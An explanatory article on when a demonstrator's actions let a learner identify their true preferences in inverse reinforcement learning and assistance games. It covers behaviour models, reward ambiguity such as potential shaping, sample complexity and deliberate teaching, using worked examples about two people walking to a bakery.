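# Information completeness in preference teaching: when a demonstrator's actions can tell a learner which preferences are the true ones

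## What it means for a demonstrator's actions to reveal a preference

In preference teaching, a demonstrator acts on their preferences, and a learner tries to infer those preferences from the actions. The demonstrator is usually a person who knows what they want, and the learner may be a household robot, a software assistant or a statistical model. The approach is attractive because people often find it easier to do something well than to write down what makes it good. It can only work if different preferences lead to different actions at least some of the time, a condition called information completeness.

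Suppose that Anna and Ben live in the same building and walk to the same bakery every morning. Anna wants only bread. Ben also likes the small park on the way, but never enough to give up his bread to spend the morning there, so they both walk past it every day. Someone who watched them for a year would have two identical records and couldn't tell which of them likes the park.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal version of the case. An agent moves around a grid with walls and always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square y on the way is also rewarding, but less so. The agent's movements fit both explanations equally well, and only a different arrangement of the walls would distinguish them.

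### The basic concepts

Researchers usually model the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards, where a reward r that arrives after t steps contributes γᵗr. An optimal policy has the highest possible value. On the morning walk, the states are street corners, the actions are directions, and the reward depends on where the walker ends up.

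The preference parameter θ determines the reward function and is unknown to the learner. It can be a single number or a long list of weights. One number is enough for the two walkers. Bread is worth 10 to both of them, and θ is the value of a morning in the park, which is 0 for Anna and 4 for Ben. A demonstration is the sequence of states and actions that the learner sees. Most of the theory assumes θ stays fixed and the demonstrator knows it.

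Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and learns good behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem for a demonstrator who acts optimally, and treated degeneracy, the existence of many rewards that fit the same behaviour, as a key issue. IRL can still be useful despite degeneracy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, describes a Google Maps project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The project improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent, which did not require every parameter to be correct.

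To infer preferences from actions, a learner needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how preferences produce actions. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists three standard models: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and the closely related causal entropy maximisation. All three treat people as roughly optimal with some noise, and are wrong to some degree in most real situations.

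Under Boltzmann rationality, a demonstrator takes an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows, behaviour approaches perfect optimality. In the choice at the park gate, ignoring discounting and with β = 0.5, Anna gives up her bread for the park on about 0.7 percent of mornings and Ben on about 4.7 percent. If both were perfectly optimal, neither would ever do so.

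A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each candidate θ, starting from a prior. After each observation, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that observation under the behaviour model for that candidate, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The resulting distribution is the posterior.

In plain IRL the learner only observes, but in an assistance game it also acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot act in a shared environment and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Both players know the prior over θ, but only the human observes its value. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that this person wants coffee, not come to want coffee itself. The paper also proves that some optimal pair of policies depends on the past only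 through the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The shared reward gives the robot a reason to learn, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) adds that it removes an incentive to deceive, because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward and not on the user's feedback.

### The condition

A teaching policy specifies how the demonstrator would act for each possible θ. The demonstrator need not intend to teach, so walking to the bakery by the shortest route counts as a teaching policy. P(h | θ) is the probability that a demonstrator with parameter θ, following the policy, produces the observed sequence h. The policy separates θ from θ′ if P(h | θ) and P(h | θ′) differ for at least one sequence h. It is information complete for a purpose if it separates every pair of parameters that the learner must tell apart for that purpose.

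The definition compares probability distributions, not single actions. With β = 0.5, Anna and Ben both walk past the park nearly every morning, but their policy still separates θ = 0 from θ = 4 because Ben stops about seven times as often. A learner who sees only one morning learns very little from this difference. Separation guarantees a reliable answer only if the learner keeps receiving demonstrations. Learning from a single demonstration requires a stronger condition, which is that one parameter produces sequences that the other almost never does.

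Whether an action separates preferences also depends on the demonstrator's whole policy. A glance at the park is quite informative if only park-lovers glance at it, but worthless as evidence if everybody does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the change in the robot's belief depends on both the action it sees and everything the human would have done under other values of θ. The environment matters for the same reason. If the bakery closes, perfectly optimal versions of Anna and Ben no longer behave alike.

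### The name

The literature on reward learning mostly uses the term "identifiability"; "information completeness" is not an established term. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single out either the parameter or its equivalence class, the set of rewards that such data cannot tell apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls a reward partially identifiable when several candidates fit even infinite data. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL shares what economists call the identification problem. Information completeness is close to these ideas, but its definition also includes how the demonstrator acts and what the learner will use the knowledge for.

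A game has complete information when the players know one another's payoffs. An assistance game lacks this by design, so *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) classifies it as an asymmetric-information game. Information completeness instead concerns whether the human's actions can remove that asymmetry during play.

The completeness axiom of decision theory, by contrast, is an assumption about the preferences themselves. It holds that between any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues against building this axiom into AI alignment, because the usual way of collecting preference data forces people to rank options they may find incomparable. Ben's preferences satisfy the axiom, but his walks still don't reveal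 them. The problem is different for a person who can't compare some options, because there may be no single θ to reveal.

### Why failure lasts

If the demonstrator's policy does not separate two parameters, more of the same evidence will not help. One line of Bayes' rule shows it:

P(θ | h) / P(θ′ | h) = [P(h | θ) / P(h | θ′)] × [P(θ) / P(θ′)]

The left side is the posterior odds, and the last factor is the prior odds. When every sequence that can occur is equally probable under θ and θ′, the middle factor is always 1. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds, no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees, how fast its computer is, or how large its model is.

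A demonstration may rule out other candidates and so make both θ and θ′ more probable, but the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. In the paperclips-and-staples game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse, for instance, one demonstration can narrow a uniform belief over [0, 1] to a uniform belief over [0, 1/3), so the remaining values are still equally likely.

Actions can shift a learner's odds between two preferences only if its behaviour model gives those actions different probabilities under each. A learner starts with even odds on whether it is watching somebody with Anna's preferences or Ben's, and sees a hundred walks straight past the park. If it assumes perfect optimality, the odds stay even. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 0.5, each walk shifts the odds by about 4 percent, and a hundred walks bring them to roughly 66 to 1 in favour of Anna's preferences.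 Whether those odds deserve any trust depends on the behaviour model, because it supplied every probability in the calculation.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found both kinds of failure in a simulation. Their robot inferred rewards using a parameter λ, which set how close to optimal it modeled the human as being. At λ = 0, it treated the human's actions as independent of θ and learned nothing. At very high λ, it assigned almost all probability to the best path, so it could not distinguish between the many values of θ that share a best path. The robot lost the least reward at intermediate settings. Because the experiment varied the robot's model of the human, it shows that actions can be equally probable under different values of θ because of the learner's assumptions as well as the demonstrator's conduct.

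An algorithm can still output a single reward function, but it then relies on its prior or on a tie-breaking rule, such as favoring rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Amin and Singh measured the resulting error. Their simulated agent lived on a 10-by-10 grid with one square worth 10, five squares worth 1 and the rest worth nothing, and the learner saw the agent's entire policy. They tried over a thousand combinations of maze and tie-breaking setting. With a single maze, the best combination still had an average worst-square error of more than 5 points. More demonstrations in that maze could not have reduced this error, because the learner already had the full policy. The rewards were synthetic and the grid was small, so the figure will not carry over to other problems.

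### How much the learner has to recover

Whether a learner needs to tell two parameters apart depends on what it will use the answer for. Skalse and colleagues formalize this by letting f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate in unlimited quantity, and g(R) be what the learner needs to compute. The data are sufficient if any two rewards that generate the same data also give the same answer, so that f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Different choices of g give different standards of completeness.

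The strictest standard requires the learner to recover the parameter itself. Even then, the learner can at best recover it up to a positive scaling and an added constant. Amin and Singh show that multiplying all state rewards by a positive number and adding a constant changes no optimal choice in any environment, so the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) express the same preferences in different units. They call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as harmless. They are concerned about experimental unidentifiability, where two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one the learner observed.

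That difference matters when the learner has to predict or act under new conditions. Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, with little variation in it. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to predict what would happen under other taxes. They concluded that lowering the car tax and raising the petrol tax would leave most citizens better off, increase revenue and cut emissions. A preference model that merely reproduced behaviour under the old tax could not support this conclusion. However, a learner usually cannot recover the parameter from one environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a formal analysis in which even unlimited feedback in a single MDP leaves some ambiguity about the reward.

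A weaker standard requires only enough information to act optimally in the demonstrated task. Here g returns an optimal policy, and the learner need not distinguish between rewards that share one. Anna and Ben's case meets this standard, because a robot that fetches Ben's bread while believing he has Anna's preferences still goes straight to the bakery, as he wants. Rewards can differ much more than theirs and still meet the standard. Potential shaping, for example, can change the reward at every step without changing optimal behaviour. Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity in most kinds of data does no harm if the learner only needs an optimal policy for the same, fixed environment. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) similarly checks whether a robot is aligned with a human without determining the robot's exact reward function.

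The third standard is whether the remaining uncertainty could change the learner's next decision. Suppose the bakery has closed and the robot must send its owner either to the park or to another bakery across town. If the trip across town is worth 5, it beats the park for both Anna and Ben, so the robot doesn't need to know whose preferences it is serving. If the trip is worth only 3, the robot does need to know. If Anna and Ben are equally likely, the mean θ is 2, so a robot that maximises expected reward picks the bakery, which is right for Anna but gives Ben one point less than the park would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this rule, that a robot that will get no further information does best by acting on the mean of its belief about θ.

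Much work on assistance adopts this standard in practice. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that reduces the uncertainty that affects its own decisions. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) gives the example of a household robot that should not ask about the colour of the wall paint while it is baking a cake. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin counts the tasks on which the agent surprises the human by acting suboptimally. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) measure the reward that the human and assistant lose compared with the best joint policies in hindsight. Neither measure penalises a false belief that never leads to a worse action.

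Knowing θ is enough to meet both of the other standards, but neither of those two always requires more than the other. A single choice within the demonstrated task may require knowing less than the whole optimal policy, while a choice outside it, like the one after the bakery closed, may require information that the task never revealed. A robot that looks only one decision ahead may also do something irreversible that turns out to matter under a preference it had no reason to investigate. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* therefore proposes that an agent pause and ask for more information when an action would destroy its option value, meaning its ability to serve other possible rewards later.

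### Ordinary behaviour and deliberate teaching

Doing a task well is sometimes enough to let a learner tell apart the preference parameters that matter, but sometimes the demonstrator has to depart from the best performance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example on a grid with two areas of high reward. The expert demonstration heads straight for the better area and stays there, which teaches the robot where the maximum is but little else. A demonstration designed to instruct visits both areas and teaches the robot much more about the reward. People seem to make this adjustment naturally. In two experiments reported in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), people who taught a task by demonstration changed their behaviour in the direction that a model of deliberate showing predicts.

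In theory, a separating policy almost always exists. For example, suppose θ lies between 0 and 1 and the demonstrator has two actions that the learner can tell apart. If the demonstrator chooses one of them with probability θ, each value of θ produces a different distribution of actions, so the policy separates every pair of values. But the learner has to know this code and needs many demonstrations to estimate the probability, and the demonstrator loses reward whenever the code selects the worse action.

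Behaviour that earns little can still be very informative. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person choosing among slot-machine arms that pay 1 or 0. The person sees the payoffs, while the robot sees only which arm the person asks for and then decides which arm to pull. Suppose the person asks for the same arm again after a payoff and a different one after a blank. Used alone, this simple strategy performs poorly because a fixed share of pulls keeps going to inferior arms. But the robot can infer from each request exactly what the last pull paid, so it can carry out the best possible strategy as if it had seen the payoffs itself. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the optimum. Unlike the usual demonstrator, who is assumed to know θ, this person is still finding out what they like. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest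 ML research paper*, a later review by one of the researchers, gives the more general result that the robot can help only if the human conveys enough information about the best arm.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) stresses, though, that the human in an assistance game wants the team to do well by the true objective, and that improving the robot's understanding is only a means to this. Ben could sit in the park one morning to show that he likes it, but he would lose 6 points' worth of bread. He has no reason to do this if the robot will only ever fetch bread.

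## Testing whether ordinary behaviour tells the preferences apart

Deliberate teaching usually reduces the demonstrator's reward, so it makes sense to check first what ordinary behaviour reveals. The simplest check assumes one fixed environment and unlimited data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, as long as every state and action keeps recurring, the learner can count how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, and these frequencies converge on the demonstrator's true policy. The learner can find the transition probabilities by counting too. If it also knows the discount factor, the reward is the only remaining unknown.

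The test compares the advantages of all actions under two preference parameters. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best action in the same state, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and worse actions have negative advantages. Two perfectly optimal demonstrators can behave identically if, in each state, the same actions have an advantage of 0 under both parameters. Two Boltzmann-rational demonstrators with the same β behave identically only if all their advantages are equal, because the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × advantage).

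Suppose two people each make a single choice between the same two options. One values the options at 3 and 1, the other at 10 and 0, so the advantages are (0, −2) for the first person and (0, −10) for the second. If both are perfectly optimal, they always take the first option, and no number of observations can tell their preferences apart. Their behaviour does differ if both are Boltzmann-rational.

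### Perfectly optimal demonstrators

Cao and colleagues trace the question of what optimal behaviour reveals to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function from optimal control policies. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* considers rewards that depend only on the current state, and characterises all those for which a given policy is optimal in a finite MDP.

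The derivation starts from the fact that a policy is optimal exactly when no departure from it helps in any state. Write V(s) for the value of following the observed policy from state s. The reward R(s) is the same whichever action the demonstrator takes there, so it cancels from the comparison. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives from the Bellman equation, only the value of the next state s′ remains:

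E[V(s′) | observed action] ≥ E[V(s′) | a], for every state s and every alternative action a.

Now suppose the reward is linear, so that R(s) = θ·φ(s). Here φ(s) lists the features of a state, such as bread or a park, and θ lists their weights. The value is then linear as well: V(s) = θ·μ(s), where μ(s) is the discounted total of each feature that the demonstrator can expect from s onwards. Substituting this into the inequality gives

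θ·Δ(s, a) ≥ 0,

where Δ(s, a) is the expected μ(s′) after the observed action minus the expected μ(s′) after a. Each such inequality confines θ to one side of a plane through the origin, which is a half-space. An environment with n states and k actions supplies n(k − 1) of them, though some may be redundant.

On the morning walk, the bakery has features (1, 0) and the park has features (0, 1). Someone who always goes to the bakery has Δ = (1, −1), so the learner learns that the weight on bread is at least the weight on the park. Anna's weights (10, 0) satisfy this, and so do Ben's (10, 4). The weights (−1, −5) of someone who dislikes both places also fit.

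If θ satisfies all the inequalities, so does every positive multiple of θ, and if two parameters satisfy them, so does their sum. The rewards that fit therefore form a cone with its tip at the origin. Data from more states can narrow the cone but never reduce it to a single reward. The zero reward always fits, and so does any other constant reward that the features can express, such as (5, 5), because a constant reward makes all actions equally good and turns every inequality into 0 ≥ 0. If the reward may also depend on the action, then any policy fits a reward that gives the same positive amount for the demonstrator's action in each state and zero for every other action. A learner that adopts this reward has concluded only that the demonstrator prefers the actions they take.

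*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* suggests choosing, from the cone, the reward that most sharply distinguishes the observed policy from the alternatives. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the same geometry and use a regularised support vector machine to find some reward that generates the given policy. Either rule may work well for that aim. But if the weights on the morning walk can range from −10 to 10, the first rule gives bread 10 and the park −10. It would wrongly attribute to Ben a strong dislike of the park, which he likes.

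### Noisy demonstrators

Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the person with payoffs of 3 and 1 takes the first option with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.881. The person with payoffs of 10 and 0 takes it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.99995. A learner with unlimited data can now tell the two apart, because the first person takes the worse option about once in eight choices and the second about once in 22,000.

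The learner has recovered the difference between the payoffs but not their level, because payoffs of 103 and 101 also give 0.881. If the learner doesn't know β, it can't recover the scale either, since payoffs of 30 and 10 give 0.881 when β = 0.1. Most identification results for noisy behaviour assume that the learner knows β, although in practice it would need some way to find β out.

The source of the noise is also ambiguous. In entropy-regularised IRL, the demonstrator gains a bonus for varying their actions. In the dynamic discrete choice models of economics, each option's reward instead receives a random shock on each occasion, which the person sees and the analyst doesn't, and the person then picks the best option. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models give every record of states and actions the same probability if the shocks are suitably scaled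 and come from a Gumbel distribution. So if Ben spends 4.7 percent of his mornings in the park, a learner cannot tell from his walks whether on those mornings he was careless or really preferred the park.

When choices have later consequences, a larger ambiguity appears. Cao and colleagues study it in the entropy-regularised model, where the value of a state takes account of the demonstrator's own future noise. In that model, the probability of an action is π(a|s) = exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]), and the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Taking the logarithm of the first equation and substituting the second gives

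R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The learner knows everything on the right side of the formula except V. Cao and colleagues prove that the observed policy puts no restriction on V. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the formula gives the only reward that has v as its value function and the observed policy as its optimal policy. Two rewards that fit the same policy therefore differ only by potential shaping, with the next state's potential averaged over the transition probabilities.

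Any v will do. Substituting it into the formula gives a reward that makes action a in state s worth Q(s, a) = v(s) + (1/β) log π(a|s). In the entropy-regularised model, the value of a state is (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)), summed over the actions. This equals v(s) because the action probabilities sum to 1, so v satisfies the value equation for that reward. Kang shows that this equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so v must be the reward's value function.

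Counting unknowns gives the same result. A reward on n states and k actions consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state.

One admissible choice is v = 0 everywhere. The reward is then (1/β) log π(a|s), which describes a short-sighted demonstrator who ignores the future and likes each action for its own sake. Someone who walks to the bakery in the rain may want bread or may enjoy walking in the rain, and a record of walks in one environment fits both explanations. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy IRL methods implicitly assume the short-sighted demonstrator.

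### A worked example

Potential shaping takes a function Φ, the potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Suppose Anna is either at home or in the bakery's café, and every hour she decides whether to stay or move to the other place. Let γ = 0.9 and the potential be 0 at home and 10 in the café.

| Hourly decision | Original reward | Change from shaping | New reward |
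|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go from home to the café | 0 | +9 | 9 |
| Stay in the café | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Go from the café to home | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Under the original rewards, the best plan is to go to the café and stay there. Staying in the café is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. At home, going to the café is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, while staying for another hour and then going is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. In the café, going home is worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. The worse action is therefore worth 0.8 less than the better one at home and 3.8 less in the café.

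Under the new rewards, being in the café is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Going there from home is worth 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, and staying at home first is still worth 17.2. Leaving the café is worth −10 + 0.9 × 18 = 6.2. The shortfalls are again 0.8 at home and 3.8 in the café. An optimal Anna makes the same choices under both rewards. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational Anna leaves home with probability 0.69 and stays in the café with probability 0.98 under both.

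The changes cancel because later losses offset the gain from entering the café. A trip there and straight back adds 9 in the first hour and −10 in the second, which is discounted to −9. If she stays for an hour in between, the discounted additions are 9, −0.9 and −8.1, which also sum to zero. If she never leaves, the hourly loss of 1 gradually cancels the 9.

The two columns would still give different impressions if read as descriptions of a person. The original Anna enjoys her time in the café, while the other Anna is thrilled to arrive, likes being there no better than being at home, and hates to leave.

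### Settling the remainder without changing the environment

Economists often fix the free numbers with an anchor action, an action whose reward the analyst already knows in every state. Kang credits the classical result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). In the example, the learner might know that an hour at home is worth 1 and an hour in the café is worth 2. Shaping changes the reward for staying in a place by −0.1 times that place's potential, so both potentials must be zero, which determines the other two rewards.

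The anchor doesn't come from the behaviour, and an error in it can produce larger errors in other rewards. If the learner wrongly believed that an hour in the café was worth 1, it would recover exactly the shaped rewards in the table. This error of 1 would lead to errors of 9 and 10, and nothing Anna did would contradict them.

A known deadline can also help. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues (2021), consider a demonstrator whose rewards stay the same over time but who has a fixed number of steps left. The learner knows what each final state is worth and sees how the policy changes as the deadline approaches. Suppose Anna is at home, her day ends after the next hour, and it makes no difference where she finishes. Under her original rewards, staying is better by 1, so with β = 1 she stays with probability 0.73. Under the shaped rewards, she would leave with probability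 0.9997.

The last decision depends only on immediate rewards, and the decision before it shows how much better it is to end up in one place than in the other. In this small world, the learner can determine the reward up to a constant from two hours, provided it watches enough days to see the final hour in both places. For general environments, Cao and colleagues give two conditions. There must be some time at which the demonstrator has a positive chance of being in any state, and different action sequences must lead to sufficiently varied amounts of time in each state. An environment that forces a person to alternate between home and office fails the first condition. Adding c to every reward at home and subtracting c/γ from every reward at the office would never change a decision there.

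### The ambiguity left by each behaviour model

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare behaviour models by which changes to the reward leave the behaviour the same. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, which introduces an ambiguity that the formula of Cao and colleagues leaves out. This ambiguity, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. It can also assign any reward to an outcome that never occurs.

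The table shows the comparison for one environment and one discount factor. Its first row assumes that the learner eventually sees every optimal action, so a demonstrator with two equally good options must sometimes take each. "Noisy" covers Boltzmann-rational demonstrators and the entropy-regularised ones of Cao and colleagues.

| Demonstrator | Reward changes that leave behaviour the same | What the learner can work out |
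|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Which policies are best |
| Noisy, β unknown | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling | How all policies rank |
| Noisy, β known | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | How all policies rank, and by how much they differ |

The ranking entries rely on Skalse and Abate's theorem that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. A noisy demonstrator is therefore more informative than a perfect one, as long as the learner has the right model of the noise. Suppose someone can go to the bakery, go to the park or stay in. A perfect demonstrator who prefers the bakery always goes there, so the learner can't tell which of the other two comes second. A noisy demonstrator sometimes goes to the park or stays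 in, and the relative frequency of these choices shows which they prefer. If the bakery then closes, the learner can use this ranking to choose between the park and staying in.

Skalse and Abate explain why comparing rewards number by number is a poor way to measure the remaining ambiguity. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 greatly changes its numbers but not how it ranks policies. A tiny reward and its negative differ very little numerically, yet they rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance based on how rewards rank policies. They measure a data source's ambiguity by its diameter, which is the largest distance between two rewards that cannot be told apart from the data. Because the diameter can depend on which policy is observed, they distinguish the worst case from the best.

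This ambiguity does no harm if the learner only has to find an optimal policy for the same task, although the first row needs its assumption about ties for this to hold. Without that assumption, a perfectly optimal demonstrator's behaviour also fits a constant reward, and a robot that adopted that reward could do anything, because every policy would be optimal.

In the two-place world, setting out for the café always ends with Anna arriving there, so the learner can't tell whether the 9 in the shaped reward belongs to setting out or to arriving. This matters when the dynamics change. Suppose roadworks block the street, and anyone who sets out ends up back at home. Anna's original rewards favour staying in, which earns 1 an hour and has a discounted value of 10. A robot that has attached the 9 to setting out will send her to the roadworks every hour, because each attempt appears to earn 9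 even though she gets nothing from it.

If the robot has attached the 9 to arriving, the blocked street does no harm, since the bonus never comes. Skalse and Abate cite a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that potential shaping preserves optimal policies under any transition probabilities. The proof covers shaping that depends on where the demonstrator actually ends up, and it requires the discount factor to stay the same. Suppose the robot uses the shaped rewards to plan for someone who shares Anna's original rewards but has a discount factor of 0.4. This more impatient person is better off staying at home, which is worth 1.67, than going to the café, which is worth 1.33. But the trip is worth 9.67 under the shaped rewards, so the robot would send this person to the café.

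Cao and colleagues show that a learner can usually determine the reward up to a constant by also observing behaviour driven by the same preferences under a second discount factor or sufficiently different dynamics.

### Larger worlds and limited data

The results so far assume a finite set of states, but a robot may have continuous positions and speeds. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) prove that the formula for the rewards that fit a policy carries over almost unchanged to general state spaces with finitely many actions. The free numbers become a free function on the state space, so describing the world more finely will not remove the ambiguity.

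They also consider how to estimate a reward from one finite record of behaviour. Their method first estimates the policy, then uses least squares to select one standard reward from all those that fit it. This gives the estimate a definite target, so they can bound its error. They state that the selection is a convention and that the other rewards explain the behaviour equally well. A small error bound therefore means that the learner is close to the standard reward, which may still differ from what the demonstrator wants.

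Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also extend identifiability results to general action spaces and obtain faster rates of learning. They study tasks of fixed length with rewards that are linear in known features. With n demonstrations, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so halving the error takes about four times as many demonstrations. They prove that no method can improve on this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, when the environment is deterministic and the model is correct.

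The bound applies to a weighted error. Each direction in the space of weights counts according to the curvature of the learner's loss function, which measures how quickly the fit to the data worsens as the weights move in that direction. If behaviour does not reveal a direction, the curvature there is zero and an error in that direction does not count. If behaviour reveals a direction only faintly, even a large error there can satisfy the bound.

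A single repeated choice shows how faint the evidence can be. Suppose a learner wants to know whether the first of two options is better by 2.0 or by 2.1, and the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The demonstrator takes the better option with probability p = 0.8808 in the first case and q = 0.8909 in the second. If the true difference is 2.0, each observed choice changes the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the truth by an average of

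p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≈ 0.000512.

A log-likelihood ratio of 3 turns even odds into about 20 to 1. The learner needs about 5,860 choices (3/0.000512) to reach that ratio on average. If the true difference is 2.1, it needs about 6,010. In either case, making that many choices takes about 16 years at one each morning.

Even after 5,860 choices, the evidence can favour the wrong value, because the ratio varies from one run of choices to another. Its standard deviation at that point is about 2.5, and by a normal approximation the evidence favours the wrong value in about 11 percent of runs. Reducing that share to 1 percent takes nearly 22,000 choices.

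A learner needs far fewer choices to make coarser distinctions. Telling a difference of 2 from a difference of 10 takes about 4 choices on average if the true difference is 2, and about 24 if it is 10. It takes longer when the true difference is 10 because each choice of the better option is only weak evidence for the larger difference, while a single choice of the worse option is strong evidence against it.

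The same gap of 0.1 also becomes harder to detect as the preference gets stronger. These figures again assume that β = 1 and that the smaller value is the true one:

| Differences to tell apart | Choices needed for an expected log-likelihood ratio of 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.0 and 0.1 | 2,400 |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | 5,860 |
| 5.0 and 5.1 | 93,000 |
| 10.0 and 10.1 | 13.7 million |

The curvature explains the pattern. For one choice between two options it equals p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the demonstrator is indifferent, 0.105 at a difference of 2 and about 0.000045 at a difference of 10. A demonstrator with a very strong preference almost never acts against it, so the learner has almost no data for measuring its strength.

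In a task with several states, the learner also has to wait for the demonstrator to reach the informative states. With β = 1, Anna spends about 3 percent of her hours at home, because she usually leaves within an hour or two and then stays in the café. The learner therefore sees her make a decision at home about once every 33 hours, on average. If Anna were perfectly optimal, she would go to the café once and stay there, so the learner would never see a second decision at home.

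Slow learning often does little harm. If a robot must decide whether to give up 2.05 to secure the first option over the second, confusing a difference of 2.0 with one of 2.1 loses its owner 0.05 each time. Slow learning can do more harm when preferences are strong. Telling a difference of 10 from one of 15 takes about 16,500 choices if the true difference is 10 and about 69,000 if it is 15. A robot deciding whether to give up 12.5 to secure the better option would lose its owner 2.5 with every wrong decision, and the owner's ordinary choices would take decades to correct the robot's mistake.

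## Acting in order to teach

A demonstrator who knows that a learner is watching can choose some actions to teach it. With β = 0.5, a robot needs about 57 of Ben's ordinary mornings, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that it is watching someone with his preferences rather than Anna's. One morning in the park shifts the odds by a factor of seven, so Ben could save the robot weeks of observation by going there on purpose. How much a demonstrator can teach this way depends on how many distinguishable things they can do and how much reward they lose by doing them.

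### How much a demonstration can convey

Suppose that actions have predictable results and the demonstrator picks one of m actions at each of k steps. There are at most mᵏ action sequences, so one demonstration can distinguish at most mᵏ values of the preference parameter. With four possible actions, four steps give 256 sequences and five steps give 1,024. The demonstrator therefore needs at least five steps to distinguish 1,000 values.

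If θ can be any number between 0 and 1, no finite demonstration can identify it exactly, because there are more values than sequences. Five steps could still place θ in one of 1,024 intervals, each about 0.001 wide. Choosing an action with probability θ doesn't make exact identification possible, because every sequence could occur under any value strictly between 0 and 1.

To reach the limit, the demonstrator needs a code. They could number the 1,000 values from 0 to 999, write the number in base 4, and let the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 stand for north, east, south and west. Value 613 is 21211 in base 4, so the demonstrator would go south, east, south, east, east. A robot that knows the code learns θ exactly after these five steps, but one that doesn't sees somebody moving south-east and may conclude that they like something over there. Theories of teaching usually have rules that exclude such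 codes, and the next section covers those rules.

The limit also does not account for reward, and most of the 1,024 sequences may be terrible ways to do the task. Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2021) study how much a sender can convey while still doing a task well in *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*. The sender receives a message unrelated to the task and then performs the task. A receiver has to work out the message from the record of the sender's actions.

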